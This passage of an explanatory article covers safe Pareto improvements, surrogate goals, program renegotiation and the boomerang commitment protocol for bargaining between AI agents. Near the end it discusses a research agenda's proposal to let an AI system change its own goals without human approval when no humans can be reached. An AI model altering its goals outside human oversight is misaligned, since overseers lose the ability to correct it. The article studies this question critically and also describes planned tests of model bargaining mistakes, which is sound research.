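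The $10 gives Bob a reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, calls this only an approximate safe Pareto improvement because the payment also makes threatening Ann slightly more attractive. Setting the amount is difficult if the two sides don't know each other's costs, an obstacle Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Bob will keep using the old threat if the new one is too expensive for him, and he will make more threats if it is too cheap.

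Surrogate goals also work only against harm that someone threatens because the victim dislikes it, so they can't stop a robber who simply wants the goods.

The most serious objection is that the target of a threat may become bolder. Suppose merchants promise to treat toy guns like real ones, so that bandits don't need real guns. Once the bandits switch, resisting no longer risks anyone's life, so the merchants would like to resist more often. Bandits who foresee this will go back to real guns.

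Defenders answer that the merchants must commit to resisting no more often than before, and that an agent whose goals have really changed won't want to resist more. Critics reply that this commitment is hard to maintain where people repeatedly choose agents to act for them, because owners whose caravans resist more often will make more money and others will copy them. A merchant known for resisting no more than before might still persuade bandits to use toy guns, but only if the bandits can tell that merchant from the rest.

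Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements in general. An improvement on the default may still be worse for Ann than some third strategy. For example, if she can commit to going Straight and Bob will adapt, she may prefer to do that herself rather than send a delegate with either set of instructions.

### Renegotiation between programs

Players may also disagree about which improvement to use. If Ann wants a clash to lead to a contest that she would win, and Bob wants one that he would win, they face the original dispute again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff given their own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, so the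 programs can still clash.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth the reverse, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its user's favorite slot because it expects the other to yield.

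To avoid this, each player wraps the program she would otherwise have submitted, her default, in one that renegotiates:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, propose one that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, make the moves the defaults would have made.

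If two assistants both propose the third slot, their users get 1 each instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating never lowers a player's expected payoff if she is certain that others won't punish her for it. Not punishing her means that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program treats hers exactly as it would have treated her default.

The players still need to propose the same outcome. In a more flexible version, each program lists the outcomes it accepts, and a fixed rule chooses one that appears on both lists. Choosing the rule creates no new conflict, because a player who prefers another rule can get the same result by changing her list. The players only have to use the same rule, much as drivers have to use the same side of the road.

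This version guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the usual Chicken table, the efficient outcomes are (3,3), (4,1) and (1,4), so each driver is guaranteed at least 1, the payoff for giving way while the other drives straight.

Ann can safely add a fallback to her list if it gives Bob no more than his own minimum or what he would have got anyway. He could have had his minimum by conceding everything, so the fallback doesn't reward him for insisting. But her list must depend on his program. If she always included the fallback, the rule might choose it even when Bob would have accepted something better for her.

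No cell in the Chicken table gives both drivers 1, but they can average 1 each by using a shared random number to make both swerve a third of the time and crash otherwise. If a crash is worth −10, they need to crash only two times in thirteen. They need some crashes because a promise to both swerve after every clash would give them 3 each. That is more than Bob gets by yielding to a stubborn driver, so it would encourage him to be stubborn too.

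The guarantee also requires Ann to be certain that Bob won't respond to her longer list by removing outcomes that she prefers. The proof shows only that adding the fallback does her no harm, so the players must choose to add it when they would otherwise be indifferent. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that everyone knows all the payoffs. Even then, players with unlucky beliefs may get no more than the minimum.

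### Keeping demands the same

A minimum of 1 removes the risk of going Straight. A driver who counts on it gets 4 by going Straight and 3 by swerving if the other swerves, and 1 with either move if the other goes Straight. Two such drivers will both go Straight and get 1 each, although they would have averaged 2 in the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation. The theorem still holds because it compares the outcome with what the same two defaults would have produced, but it doesn't rule out players choosing more aggressive defaults.

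In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known about a refusal in advance.

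The two drivers who count on the minimum do the same. They submit their programs independently, so neither driver's demand responds to whether the other participates, but each demands more because they expect the other to participate. Chicken therefore gives some reason to want the second condition, though the agenda leaves open whether agents need it.

Both conditions are hard to check because they concern what an agent would have demanded in a situation that never arose. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since the other side could inspect the change to the agent's goals. The agenda also reports that the 2024 procedure offers the fallback even to programs that renegotiate aggressively, so they risk little by doing so. Making the offer conditional on the other side's restraint seems like a simple fix, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

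### Commitments that come back

These methods reduce the harm from a clash but leave the conflicting demands in place. The boomerang protocol instead gives agents time to withdraw a commitment after seeing the other side's. It needs a public system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment.

Suppose the delay is one minute. One second after the start, Ann publishes a commitment to go Straight. Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Before the delay ends, each sends the system a final decision in scrambled form, which nobody can read but anyone can check later. Because Bob published second, he may make his decision depend on Ann's, but she may not make hers depend on his. Bob writes that he will withdraw his commitment unless Ann withdraws hers, and Ann writes that she will keep hers. When the system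 reveals the decisions, Ann's commitment becomes binding and Bob's lapses, so he swerves.

The decisions stay secret so that agents don't race to look determined. If Ann could prove early that she would keep her commitment, Bob would hurry to prove the same. The protocol therefore lets anyone cancel the commitment if they learn a decision too soon.

But the drivers still race to publish first, since the first can expect 4 and the second only 1. The protocol allows this race but is meant to prevent any others. An additional rule lets the drivers improve on the race's outcome. Bob can offer to pay Ann 1.1 if both swerve, which would leave her with 4.1 and him with 1.9. If Bob allows it, Ann can then make her decision depend on this later offer.

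Both sides can tell from the time of publication who should yield, just as animals can when their custom is to leave a territory to its occupant, but that doesn't force Bob to yield. He could keep his commitment because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness, or because his policy is never to yield to someone who moved first. Agents could also bind themselves outside the system, or pay a reliable third party to submit a decision the agents have already announced. The protocol is therefore useful only if nearly everyone makes their commitments through it.

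### How early choices could rule out these improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help. It worries, however, that the systems or their developers will first make these improvements impossible, for example through hasty commitments.

Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI system that fixes its demands first may set them high because it knows that, once it adopts a surrogate goal, threats will no longer hurt what it cares about. This can remove the other side's incentive to agree to the surrogate goal and give it reason to keep using real threats.

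Other choices could leave an agent unable to adopt the improvement even if both sides wanted it. For example, if developers forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, and a war between AI systems kills everyone who could approve, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and argues that this would add very little risk. Whether it would depends on whether the system can be trusted to recognize that a change is a surrogate goal and that no humans can be reached, since developers have good reasons to forbid other changes to its goals.

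The Center is designing tests for such mistakes in current AI models. Some measure behavior, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, or fails to suggest an improvement that is clearly advisable. Others measure understanding:

- whether a model can tell if a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement after reading a definition
- whether it reasons correctly about the other side's incentives
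- whether it is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree
- whether it looks for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when it has the time and tools to do so

The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. They also want to see whether simple measures help, such as giving a model reading material on the subject.

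When the agenda appeared, these tests were mostly plans, with one preliminary example of a failure. The Center's informal impression, from its own experience, was that the models of the time were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. The Center expects that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will carry over to later ones.
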